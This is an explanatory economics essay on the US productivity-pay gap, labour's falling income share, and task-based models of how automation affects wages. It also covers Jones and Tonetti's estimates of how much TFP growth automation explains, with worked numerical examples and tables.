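Unions have a clearer effect on how pay is divided among workers than on labour's total share. Using American surveys going back to 1936, Farber, Herbst, Kuziemko and Naidu (2021) found in *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* that union households earned roughly 10% to 20% more than similar non-union households throughout the period. When unions were at their largest, their members were less educated than other workers, so the extra pay narrowed the gap between rich and poor. Farber and colleagues attribute to unions a significant part of the fall in American inequality between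 the mid-1930s and the late 1940s, after a 1935 law protected the right to organise. Unions can therefore raise typical pay even if the average does not change.

### American productivity and pay since 1973

The best-known evidence that pay no longer keeps pace with output comes from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank that favours stronger unions. EPI measures typical pay as the average hourly wages and benefits of production and non-supervisory workers, who make up about 80% of the private-sector workforce. It measures productivity as output per hour across the whole economy, after subtracting depreciation (the wearing out of equipment and buildings). The growth rates below come from the quarterly figures in EPI's *The widening productivity-pay gap*, which run to the third quarter of 2026.

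| Period | Productivity growth | Growth in typical pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 115% | 94% |
| 1973–1979 | 1% | −2% |
| 1979–1995 | 18% | −2% |
| 1995–2007 | 26% | 13% |
| 2007–2019 | 16% | 13% |
| 2019–2026 | 14% | 6% |

From the end of 1979 to the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose by 96% and typical pay by 33%. Had pay kept pace, it would now be 47% higher. *Wages, Inequality, and the Roots of America's Affordability Crisis*, published by the AFT, an American teachers' union, reports that typical pay grew 83% as fast as productivity in the three decades after the Second World War and about 43% as fast after 1979.

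Pay and productivity grew together until about 1957, and then pay began to lag. By early 1973 pay was already about 10% behind, although EPI describes the two as having moved in lockstep until the 1970s.

### What the gap consists of

Some comparisons of productivity and pay exaggerate the gap between them, commonly because they count only cash wages and leave out benefits. Another mistake is to ignore depreciation, since income that firms must spend on replacing worn-out equipment cannot raise anyone's living standards.

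Part of the gap also comes from price indexes, because American consumer prices have risen faster than output prices. In a 2015 Economic Policy Institute paper, *Understanding the Historic Divergence Between Productivity and a Typical Worker's Pay*, Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel estimated that inequality accounted for more than two-thirds of the gap between productivity and median pay from 1973 to 2014, and the difference between consumer and output prices for the rest.

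EPI's current chart includes benefits and subtracts depreciation. It also aims to measure productivity by how much consumption the output could fund, which is why EPI's *The Productivity–Pay Gap* attributes all of the remaining gap between productivity and typical pay to inequality. Winship replaces the consumer price index with one that shows lower inflation, which makes typical pay grow faster. But adjusting productivity with the same index makes it grow faster too, and the gap does not close.

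"Inequality" here means both that highly paid employees have gained more than typical workers and that profits and other capital income have grown faster than pay. The relative importance of these two changes has shifted. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) cites official figures that put labour's share at 63.9% in early 2000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) puts it at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026. Labour's share therefore fell by 17% of its original size. Over the same years, typical pay also fell by 17% relative to productivity in EPI's series.

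The match may be partly luck, because the two series cover different parts of the economy and statisticians have revised the labour share since the 2000 figure came out. Still, the match suggests that typical workers' pay has fallen behind output since 2000 mainly because workers' pay as a whole has. Before then, the main cause was the growing gap between typical workers and the highest paid.

Even well-paid employees' wages have grown more slowly than productivity. Wages at the 90th percentile, which are higher than those of nine in ten workers, grew by 1.1% a year between 1979 and 2025, according to the Coalition on Human Needs' *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled*. EPI's measure of productivity grew by about 1.4% a year.

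### Does productivity still raise pay?

The gap between productivity and pay can widen even if productivity growth still raises pay, because something else may be holding pay down. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers tested whether productivity still raises pay in *Productivity and Pay* (2017) by checking whether American pay grew faster when productivity grew faster. They smoothed out short-term swings and allowed for unemployment, which affects workers' ability to ask for higher pay.

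An extra percentage point of productivity growth should come with an extra point of pay growth if pay fully reflects productivity, and with none if the link has broken. Stansbury and Summers found that, from 1973 to 2016, it came with 0.7 to 1 points of extra growth in average and median pay, and 0.4 to 0.7 points in the pay of production and non-supervisory workers. They concluded that productivity growth still raises typical pay, but that other forces have been pushing it down.

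EPI's figures partly fit that description. Typical pay did not grow between 1979 and 1995, when productivity grew slowly, and rose by 13% between 1995 and 2007, when productivity grew faster. But typical pay rose by another 13% between 2007 and 2019, although productivity growth had slowed again.

Stansbury and Summers also tested whether technology caused the gap. They reasoned that if it did, the gap should widen faster when productivity is growing quickly, but they found little evidence of this. The result counts against the simplest technological explanation but cannot rule out every such explanation, since a new machine could move income from workers to owners while adding little to productivity.

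### The case for bargaining power

EPI thinks wages fell behind output because workers lost bargaining power. It argues that from the late 1970s American governments tolerated higher unemployment to control inflation, let the minimum wage fall behind, failed to protect unions from hostile employers, cut taxes on top incomes and deregulated industries such as trucking and airlines.

The argument depends on how employers set pay. In a fully competitive labour market, a firm that underpays its workers loses them to a rival, so policy can do little to raise wages without reducing employment. An EPI report on technology and the labour market relies instead on work by the economist Alan Manning, who points out that changing jobs is difficult. A worker may have to find new childcare, switch health insurance and leave friends behind, so an employer can pay workers somewhat less than they are worth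 to the firm and still keep most of them. Pay can then settle anywhere within a range, and unions, minimum wages and the level of unemployment help determine where. This would explain why many studies find that large increases in the minimum wage have no significant effect on employment.

EPI's best historical example against the idea that new technology holds down typical pay is the late 1990s. Typical pay rose by 6.5% between the end of 1995 and the end of 2000, after 16 years without growth, and unemployment fell, even as the internet spread quickly and productivity growth sped up.

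EPI goes too far, though, when it says that policy decisions drove the gap "near-entirely". Most of the policies on its list date from the late 1970s and 1980s, but pay had begun to lag before then, and the large fall in labour's share came after 2000. Labour's share has also fallen in other advanced economies, whose policies differed, and Crafts cites several studies that attribute a substantial part of that fall to automation or cheaper capital. Bargaining power is a good explanation for part of the gap, particularly before 2000, but nobody has shown that it explains nearly all of it.

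### The latest figures

The American labour share was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the BLS series began in 1947. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that output per hour rose by 2.1% over the year to that quarter, close to its average since the end of 2019. But BLS's *Second Quarter 2026, Revised* shows that real hourly compensation was 0.1% lower than a year earlier.

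A broader measure shows the same decline. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of all US income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which employees received less than half. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that corporate profits reached a record share in the same quarter. The 49.6% figure is lower than the BLS one partly because it leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work.

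It is less clear whether pay itself has been unusually weak. The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group at the Brookings Institution, compared several measures of real pay with their long-run trends. Adjusting for inflation with the government's broader consumer price index, it found that all but one had been at or above trend since 2023. The exception, which tracks pay for a fixed mix of jobs, was below trend. Pay can be close to its trend while labour's share falls, because productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the previous twelve years.

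## How can machines that replace workers raise wages?

Acemoglu and Johnson recount that in 1819 the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he reversed his view in a chapter added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, writing that workers who thought machines often harmed them were correct rather than prejudiced.

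David Ricardo's earlier argument was much like the one the think tank ITIF makes today. Competition would force down the price of machine-made goods, so workers could buy more with the same money wages. Suppose a machine let the same workers make four times as many stockings, but people wanted only twice as many. Half the stocking makers would lose their jobs, but the capital that had employed them would still exist, and its owner would hire them to make something else.

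Ricardo now saw that the capital might not be available to hire the displaced workers. He imagined a business owner who both farms and manufactures, with £20,000 of capital, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays wages. Each year the workers produce goods worth £15,000, which covers the wages and leaves £2,000 of profit. One year the owner sets half the workers to building a machine.

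| | Before | While building the machine | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and other necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Owner's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The owner ends up with a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of goods. After taking his usual profit, he has £5,500 left for wages. He is no poorer, but he can employ fewer than half as many workers as before.

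Ricardo argued that workers lose when an owner builds a machine with money that would otherwise have paid their wages. He thought this was unusual, because inventions arrive gradually and owners mostly build machines out of new savings. Cheaper goods would also help owners save more, and he expected those savings soon to employ as many people as before. He opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home.

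In another of his cases, which is harder to dismiss, a farmer with a hundred men finds that the food for fifty of them could feed horses instead, and that the horses would produce more. Total output rises, but the demand for labour falls unless the extra income is large enough to employ the fifty men as well.

Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that events in the cotton industry changed Ricardo's mind. Spinning machines had made yarn so cheap that handloom weaving boomed and took in many former spinners. Power looms then replaced the weavers, who had few other trades to turn to.

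### Dividing production into tasks

Many economic models cannot reproduce the outcome Ricardo feared, in which machines hurt workers, because they treat a new machine as if it added to capital or labour. *Modeling Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) shows that, under competition, a technology that acts like extra capital always raises wages because each worker has more to work with. A technology that acts like extra labour lowers wages only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below capital's share of income. Modern estimates of the elasticity are much higher than that, although Allen's model of early industrial Britain assumes one this low.

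In task models, people do every task until someone invents a machine for it, after which either people or capital can do it. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, trace the idea to a 1961 paper by David Champernowne. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, made it part of a model of economic growth. The machines in his model need less labour but more capital, so firms buy them only where wages are high enough. Countries that are already productive therefore adopt them first and increase their productivity lead.

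In Zeira's model, wages rise even though machines take over tasks. Displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, where the machines' output makes their work more valuable. Higher wages then make it worthwhile to install machines for more tasks.

Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automation can raise or lower wages because it has two opposing effects. The displacement effect lowers demand for labour because the same number of workers must find work in fewer tasks. The productivity effect raises demand for labour because cheaper production increases output, which increases demand for the tasks people still do. Wages can also rise if investors build more capital, machines get better at tasks they already do, or firms create new tasks for people.

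### A worked example

Suppose production consists of many tasks, and machines do a share β of them. One machine does as much as one worker in any task that machines can do, and there are k machines per worker. If machines and workers are spread evenly over their tasks, each automated task gets k/β machines and each of the others gets 1/(1−β) workers. Without machines, each task would get one worker.

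Suppose also that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, so each task always receives the same share of spending. Output per worker (y) and the product wage (w) are then:

ln y = β ln(k/β) + (1−β) ln(1/(1−β))

w = (1−β)y

The first equation averages the logarithms of the work done in each task. The second follows because labour's share of income equals the share of tasks that people do. The rest goes to the owners of machines, so each machine earns a rent of βy/k.

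| Share of tasks automated (β) | Machines per worker (k) | Output per worker | Wage | Rent of one machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.84 | 1.29 | 0.55 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.96 | 1.18 | 0.78 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2.59 | 1.55 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 2.79 | 1.95 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 3.41 | 2.05 | 0.34 |

When β rises from 0.3 to 0.4, labour's share of income falls from 70% to 60%, a drop of 14%. With one machine per worker, output rises by only 6%, so the wage falls from 1.29 to 1.18. With four machines per worker, output rises by 22% and the wage rises from 1.95 to 2.05.

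The same invention has opposite effects because machines are much cheaper, relative to workers, where they are plentiful. Before the change, a machine costs 43% as much as a worker when k is 1, but only 11% as much when k is 4. For a small increase in automation, the wage rises only if:

ln(w/r) > 1/(1−β)

Here r is the rental price of a machine. The left side is the proportional gain in output from giving tasks to the cheaper machine, and the right side is the proportional fall in labour's share. When machines do 30% of tasks, the wage rises only if a worker costs more than about 4.2 times as much as a machine. So a machine that cuts a firm's cost for a task by more than half can lower wages across the economy.

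That calculation holds the number of machines fixed. If k then grows from 1 to 2, the wage recovers from 1.18 to 1.55, well above its starting level. But automation does not explain all of this gain, since the wage would have reached 1.59 if k had doubled without any new automation.

A fairer test uses the amount of investment that the automation itself would cause. The automation raises the rent of a machine from 0.55 to 0.78, which gives investors a reason to build more. If they keep building until the rent falls back to 0.55, k reaches 1.79 and the wage reaches 1.49, 15% higher than before the invention.

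If machine rents return to their original level after automation makes production cheaper, workers receive the whole saving. Competition keeps the price of output equal to its cost, which here consists only of wages and machine rents. With rents unchanged, wages have to rise until cost equals price again. How long this takes depends on how fast people save and invest. In Allen's model of Britain, it took about two generations.

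### "So-so" automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that workers have less to fear from brilliant machines than from "so-so" ones, which are just good enough for firms to adopt. Both kinds displace workers, but a brilliant machine increases output much more and so creates more demand for labour elsewhere to offset the loss.

The worked example shows how unequal the two effects can be. With half a machine per worker and β at 0.3, a machine costs 14% less than a worker. If an invention lets machines do more tasks, firms will automate only until β reaches one-third, where machines and workers cost the same. Output rises by about 0.3%, but the wage falls by 4.5%.

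Machines that are better than mediocre can also lower wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that, if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.7 and people and machines are equally productive in every task, displacement outweighs the productivity effect over a range of capital-to-output ratios. America's ratio, about three, is comfortably within that range. This result also takes the amount of capital as fixed, so it describes the immediate effect of automation, before new investment.

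Firms may also automate more than is good for the economy. If the government subsidises capital, for instance, a machine can be cheaper than a worker for the firm but not for society, and the firm will install it anyway.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that if machines improve gradually, a firm switches to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker. The switch itself saves nothing, so it adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving quickly while a worker's productivity rises slowly.

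A machine that is only so-so when firms install it may raise wages a great deal later. The effect on wages also depends on why firms had not automated sooner. If machines could not do the task at all, a sudden invention can displace workers with little gain in output. If machines could do it but cost too much, a general improvement in machines leads firms to automate a few more tasks, but also increases output in all the tasks that machines already do. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that wages rise in that case.

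### Better machines and new tasks

Improving the machines in a task that is already automated displaces no workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the deepening of automation, and it always increases the demand for labour. In the worked example, doubling every machine's productivity has the same effect as doubling the number of machines, and with β at 0.4 it raises the wage from 1.18 to 1.55.

New tasks help workers more directly, because they raise labour's share. Suppose the wage has fallen to 1.18, and firms then create enough new work for people to bring labour's share back from 60% to 70%. Even if output stays at 1.96, the wage rises to 1.37, higher than before the automation.

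In Zeira's original model, labour's share of income falls towards zero as machines take over more tasks, but the actual share has stayed far above zero through two centuries of mechanisation. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, fix this problem by letting inventors create new, more complex versions of existing tasks in which people have an advantage over machines. If these new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones, labour's share stays constant and wages grow with output, but if they appear more slowly, labour's share falls. *A Task-Based Approach to Inequality* (2024) links the fall in labour's share over the last thirty years to faster automation and slower progress in technologies that complement people.

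New tasks may also help explain why British wages rose late. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new tasks became central to industrialisation only with the railways of the 1830s, and widespread only after about 1850. But the worked example shows that growing capital could also have produced a delay, so we cannot tell from the timing alone whether new tasks or capital growth mattered more.

### When human work becomes the bottleneck

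Wages can also keep rising without new tasks if existing tasks are poor substitutes for one another. A restaurant with an automatic dishwasher still needs a cook, and ten more dishwashers will not replace the cook. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, output depends mostly on whatever is scarcest. As machines multiply, the work that people still do becomes scarce relative to the rest, so wages for it rise.

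Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describe a race between automation and the accumulation of machines. Automating more tasks raises capital's share of income. Accumulating more machines lowers it, because automated goods become so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their income on them even while using more. The economist William Baumol observed this second effect in the 1960s, when he noted that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy while slow-growing services take up more of it. Slow productivity growth is also why an hour of teaching does not become cheaper relative to wages.

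The worked example can include this effect. If the elasticity between tasks is 0.5 instead of one, the equations become:

y = 1 / (β²/k + (1−β)²)

w = (1−β)² × y²

The table shows an economy that automates most of its work and never creates a new task. Each row uses the number of machines that keeps labour's share at two-thirds.

| Share of tasks automated | Machines per worker | Output per worker | Wage |
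|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 75% | 18 | 10.7 | 7.1 |
| 90% | 162 | 66.7 | 44.4 |

In the last row, people do only a tenth of the tasks but still receive two-thirds of the income. Each worker can concentrate on a few tasks that the economy cannot do without, and machines supply everything else cheaply. With an elasticity of one, labour's share of income would have fallen to 10%.

Automation raises wages only if there are enough machines. If the number of machines per worker stayed at 18 while automation rose from 75% to 90% of tasks, output would still grow, but the wage would fall from 7.1 to 3.3 and labour's share of income would fall to 18%.

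Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy that automates a constant fraction of its remaining tasks each year. Output grows steadily, and labour's share settles at about two-thirds. They acknowledge that other assumptions about the pace of automation would give different results, and that economists don't know enough to choose between them. Their model therefore explains how labour's share could have stayed fairly stable, but not why automation and investment advanced at the rates needed to keep it so.

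Most of the evidence supports an elasticity of substitution below one. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3 on average, and two other recent papers with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because firms can also substitute capital for labour by automating more tasks. They also point to computers, which have become far more powerful and more common. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, its share of income should have grown. Its share of American business income did rise from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, but it has since fallen to 3.0%.

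A low elasticity of substitution between tasks is a problem for some explanations based on new tasks. In Nakamura and Zeira's model, new tasks add to the old ones, and firms adopt all of them only if the elasticity is above one. When every task is essential, adding tasks creates more potential bottlenecks in production. Acemoglu and Restrepo avoid this problem by having new tasks replace old ones.

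Jones and Tonetti go further and leave out new tasks altogether. In their model, farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. They treat apparently new work as a new way of doing an old task. The disagreement is partly about what to call a task, since repairing tractors would ordinarily be called new work, but it also affects what to expect for wages. If wages depend on new tasks, they are in danger whenever inventors stop creating work for people, whereas if they depend on bottlenecks, they are safe as long as there is some essential task that machines cannot do.

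### When automation lowers wages

The results above in which wages rise depend on three conditions. Labour must be scarce relative to capital, investors must be able and willing to build more machines, and people must still have tasks that machines cannot do. Wages can fall if any of these conditions is not met.

If the number of workers grows as fast as the number of machines, labour never becomes scarcer. In the first version of the worked example, k stays at 1 and the wage stays at 1.18, however much the economy invests. A large reserve of underemployed farm workers, as in Arthur Lewis's account of poor countries, would have a similar effect. Automation might still create jobs, but employers could fill them without raising pay.

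If investment does not respond, the wage also stays at 1.18. This could happen because people save little, because capital goes abroad, as Ricardo feared, or because investors put their money into something that does not help workers. In an essay on full automation, the economist Trammell imagines an economy with two kinds of production, one using machines alone and the other using workers with tools. If the machines-only kind improves much faster, investors move capital into it and leave workers with fewer tools. Wages then fall even though total capital is growing. Wages rise instead if the technology that workers use improves fast enough to keep up.

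The most serious failure of machines to raise wages would come from the loss of the last human tasks. With an elasticity of one and four machines per worker, the wage is highest when machines can do about 42% of tasks, then falls to 1 when they can do 80%. At that point a worker costs no more than a machine, so firms have no reason to automate further. If machines can do every task, output per worker is k + 1 and the wage is 1, no matter how many machines the economy builds.

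The bottleneck does not guarantee high wages either. In the economy with 162 machines per worker, the wage is 44.4 when only people can do the last tenth of the tasks. If machines can also do those tasks as well as people, the wage drops to 1, although output more than doubles.

In an 1821 letter quoted by Acemoglu and Johnson, Ricardo warned that if machinery could do all the work that people do, there would be no demand for labour. In the model, however, employers would still hire people at a wage equal to the cost of the machine that could replace them, so whether the wage is good depends on that cost. Trammell points out that wages could even rise if human-like robots were expensive to build compared with the ordinary tools that people and robots both use. Adding robots would then be like adding people, and the extra output could pay for more tools for everyone.

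Wages can fall if robots and people also share a fixed supply of land or minerals, because every additional robot leaves less for each worker, human or robot. In Trammell's simplest case, the wage halves whenever the combined amount of robot and human labour quadruples. He thinks this effect would be weak at first, since only a small part of income now goes to natural resources.

All these models also assume, not quite accurately, that workers are interchangeable and that employers pay them the value of what they add to output. A weaver who cannot do any other job may lose most of his income while average wages rise. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers without votes or the right to form unions may get little of the gain even when their work becomes more valuable.

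## How much of the growth has been credited to automation?

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950, American private business would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (TFP) between 1950 and 2023. Under another definition in the same paper, automation contributed nothing to this growth. Other economists have estimated how much a falling labour share added to wages, or how much work machines displaced and how much new work appeared.

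### Adding schooling to growth accounting

With a term for workers' skills, the growth accounting equation becomes:

growth of output per hour = capital's share × growth of capital per hour + labour's share × growth of skill per hour + TFP growth

Statisticians measure workers' skill by their wages. Suppose graduates earn 1.6 times as much as other workers, and their share of all hours worked rises from 10% to 40%. Each graduate hour then counts as 1.6 ordinary hours, so the average hour worked rises from 1.06 to 1.24 ordinary hours, or by 17%. If two-thirds of income goes to labour, schooling has added about 11% to output per hour.

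Charles Jones split American growth in this way in *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2016). Output per hour grew by about 2.5% a year between 1948 and 2013, of which he credits 0.3 percentage points to education and experience, 0.1 to capital and 2.0 to TFP. Capital's part is small because he counts only the growth of capital relative to output. When higher productivity makes investment more profitable, firms buy more machines, and he credits the resulting growth to productivity. The equation above credits it to capital. The middle column below converts his figures to that method, assuming that capital receives a third of income.

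| Source of growth (percentage points a year) | Extra machines credited to capital | Extra machines credited to productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Education and experience | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| TFP | 1.3 | 2.0 |

The same machines account for more than a third of growth by one method and almost none by the other.

In Crafts's rougher split for Britain, total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for about 70% of the growth in output per worker between 1830 and 1860. Between 1800 and 1830, TFP grew slightly faster than output per worker because the population was outgrowing the supply of land. The split has no separate term for schooling, so TFP includes any gain from schooling.

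None of these splits isolates automation, because part of a new machine's effect counts as capital deepening and part as total factor productivity (TFP). Capital deepening also includes investment that isn't automation, such as new houses and extra looms of an old design.

### Machines, people and everything else

Jones and Tonetti use a task model to separate automation from other sources of TFP growth. Their model has three kinds of productivity: how good machines are at the tasks they do, how good people are at theirs, and "other" productivity, such as better product quality, which raises the value of everything produced. TFP growth is then:

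TFP growth = people's productivity growth + other productivity growth + capital's share × (machines' productivity growth − people's productivity growth)

The last term, called the automation effect, is the extra growth an economy gets because machines improve faster than people. Capital's share of income measures how much the machines' tasks matter.

In American private business, TFP grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, and capital's share averaged 35%. The other terms depend on how quickly machines took over tasks. When they take over a task, people concentrate on the tasks that remain, and each of those gets more labour. Since every task is essential in this model, output per hour rises even if nobody gets better at anything. The annual gain is:

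automation rate / (1 − elasticity of substitution between tasks)

The automation rate is the percentage of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. Jones and Tonetti estimate it at 1.7% and assume an elasticity of 0.3, so the gain from automation is about 2.4% a year. Output per hour, adjusted for changes in labour's share, grew by only 2.3% a year. That leaves about −0.1% a year for improvements in people and other productivity combined. To produce TFP growth of 1.2%, machines must have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, since −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 is about 1.2. The gap was more than 3 points in every industry they studied.

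These gaps are minimum estimates if machines first take over the tasks with the highest labour costs. Jones and Tonetti justify this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as complex calculation, are often easy for machines, while walking and seeing are easy for people but hard for machines. If automation began with tasks that needed little labour, it freed fewer workers, and the estimated gaps could be too large.

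The finding that people barely improved over seventy years does not count the gains from expanding education, because the official TFP figures already exclude them. Jones and Tonetti think a graduate today would probably be only slightly better than one from 1950 at writing an essay or inverting a matrix without a computer.

Some support for the task model does not depend on the automation rate. In a standard model without tasks, the same data imply that American capital became 1.0% less effective each year, which is hard to believe of a period that included the spread of computers. In the task model, capital can appear to deteriorate because automation spreads it across more tasks, leaving less for each.

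### Measuring automation with ChatGPT

No official statistics record what share of tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti asked Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports, to estimate it. For each industry, the tool listed 100 or more essential tasks that people could in principle perform. It then estimated, at ten-year intervals, how much of each task was automated. Jones and Tonetti averaged the results, giving every task equal weight.

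By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people fell from 67% to 19%, which gives the rate of 1.7% a year.

The paper calls this a "heroic measurement", and its instructions to ChatGPT are a further reason for caution. For motor vehicles, ChatGPT was told to list tasks that existed both in 1950 and today, including those now fully mechanised. This leaves out work that appeared after 1950, so the list probably overstates the automated share of all work. The instructions also refer to "the fraction of farms" that had automated each task, presumably left over from the agriculture version.

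### Freezing automation in 1950

Automation contributed nothing to growth under the definition that counts only a firm's switch from a worker to a machine, because the switch saves nothing at first. That definition leaves out the later gains as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth comes from new firms. Apple and Google added little in their first year, but if every firm founded since 1900 counts as new, new firms account for nearly all growth.

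The calculation that includes the later gains uses a hypothetical economy in which machines, people and other productivity improve at their historical rates, but machines never take over tasks that people were doing in 1950. Machines become extremely productive at the third of tasks they already do. Those tasks become so cheap that capital's share of income falls almost to zero, whereas its actual share was 42% in 2023. Machines still improve faster than people, but only at tasks that hardly affect total output any more.

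Total factor productivity (TFP) growth then falls by 1.0 percentage point a year, or 87% of the total. By 2023 TFP would have been about 1.1 times its 1950 level, instead of 2.4 times. Output per hour grew by roughly 2.2% a year, so the lost percentage point is a little under half of that growth. This doesn't include the further loss from investment that lower productivity would have discouraged.

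| Sector | Automation frozen from | Actual TFP growth a year | Share of TFP growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 1.2% | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 3.3% | 28% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 1.7% | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 1.7% | 50% |
| Software and publishing | 1987 | 1.8% | 50% |
| Computers and electronics | 1987 | 12.8% | 20% |

The lower figures for individual industries partly reflect the later start, which gives the losses less time to build up. The low figure for agriculture is more surprising, because the tractor and the combine harvester are standard examples of labour-saving machines. Jones and Tonetti give two reasons. Capital receives a much larger share of income in farming (65.5% in 2021), so freezing automation does not push that share close to zero. The gap between how fast machines and people improved was also slightly smaller in farming, at 3.2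 points a year.

The thought experiment assumes that inventors would have improved machines just as quickly even if firms could not have put them to new uses. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research would probably have shifted. The 87% is therefore a way of measuring automation's role, not a prediction of what a ban on new automation would have done.

### Why estimates range from "around half" to 134%

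In the January 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti estimated that 134% of the growth in total factor productivity (TFP) would have been lost without new automation, meaning that TFP would have fallen. That estimate assumed an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks. In March they lowered the elasticity to 0.3, arguing that it must be below the elasticity between capital and labour, and the estimated loss fell to 87%.

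Between those versions, they presented the work in an online talk, and the Princeton centre that hosted it published a summary by a PhD student, Balsinde. In that summary, *Past Automation and Future*, Balsinde puts automation's share of past growth at "Around half" but does not explain the figure. It probably comes from their slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*, in which Jones and Tonetti (2026) conclude that automation accounts for "More than 50%" of growth and that the typical sector would have lost 40% to 70% of its TFP growth without automation. The same slides give 134% for private business as a whole. "Around half" is therefore a fair description of several industries since 1987, and still is on the March figures, while the 87% is for all private business since 1950.

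The March version (0.4) may not be the latest. The blog Bayesian Investor, which discussed the paper in July 2026, cites an elasticity of 0.2. In the March calculations, the loss for private business is 57% with an elasticity of 0.1 and 87% with 0.3, so 0.2 would give a loss between those figures if nothing else changed.

The automation rate matters even more than the elasticity. When Jones and Tonetti halve ChatGPT's estimate of the rate, the gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. They don't report how much growth would be lost in this case, but even if capital's share fell from 42% to zero, a gap of 0.1 would lower growth by only 0.04 points a year, less than 4% of TFP growth. These are minimum estimates, so automation may have contributed more, but the method would no longer show that it had contributed much.

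The January version was less sensitive because its elasticity was higher. Halving the rate still produced a loss of 45%. In that version, Jones and Tonetti called their use of ChatGPT the "weak link" in the results and said they planned to improve it.

Critics have mostly objected to the paper's forecasts for AI rather than its account of the past. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, calls the historical exercise "very reasonable". But one of his objections applies to history too. In the model, either a person or a machine does each task, but in practice they often work together. An architect using design software may design better buildings as well as draw faster. If machines have made people better at their own tasks, the model credits some of the resulting growth to replacing people.

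Bayesian Investor questions the fixed list of tasks, mainly because of how general-purpose AI might change it. The fixed list is also a weakness in the historical estimate, since the measured automation rate might be much lower if the list included new work.

Growth in Jones and Tonetti's account comes mainly from machines getting better at the tasks they already did, but economists using similar models disagree about whether machines kept improving in this way. According to Jones and Tonetti, Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu (2024) found, using an earlier model, that machines' average productivity at their tasks had barely grown in American manufacturing since 1960. The results are not directly comparable, because the earlier model assumes that people's productivity at each task never changes.

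### Did a falling labour share raise wages?

In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate automation's effect on wages from the identity that the average product wage equals labour's share of income times output per hour. Automation that reduces labour's share by 1%, for example from 60% to 59.4%, lowers the wage by 1% if output per hour does not change. But they estimate that in the United States it also raises output per hour by about 3.4%, so the wage rises by about 2.4%.

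One study divides wage growth into the effects of TFP growth, capital deepening and changes in labour's share. The American labour share fell by about 0.1% a year between 1954 and 2019, which the study estimates raised wages by about 0.24% a year. That is 15.7% of real wage growth over the period, and TFP growth and capital deepening account for nearly all the rest. In eleven other rich countries (Japan, the United Kingdom and nine members of the European Union), labour's share rose by an average of 0.06% a year between 1995 and 2021. The study estimates that this slowed wage growth, a contribution of −6.1%.

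Both results depend on the units in which Autor and Kausik measure capital. In their formula, the gain in output from a 1% fall in labour's share is approximately:

labour share × natural logarithm of capital per hour

The logarithm of a quantity depends on its units. Measuring labour in minutes instead of hours would make capital per unit of labour 60 times smaller and lower its logarithm by 4.1, without any change in the economy.

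The table repeats their US calculation in different units. With an assumed average labour share of 62% and their estimate of 0.92 for the elasticity of substitution, their result implies average capital of about $180 per hour worked.

| Unit of capital per unit of labour | Amount | Effect on wages of a 1% fall in labour's share | Share of US wage growth credited to the falling labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
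| Index, with the period's average as 1 | 1 | −1.0% | −7% |
| Dollars per minute | 3 | −0.3% | −2% |
| Dollars per hour | 180 | +2.4% | 16% |
| Cents per hour | 18,000 | +5.7% | 37% |

Re-estimating their equation using minutes would also change the elasticity. But the elasticity would have to fall to about 0.2 to restore the positive effect, and their approximation is valid only near one.

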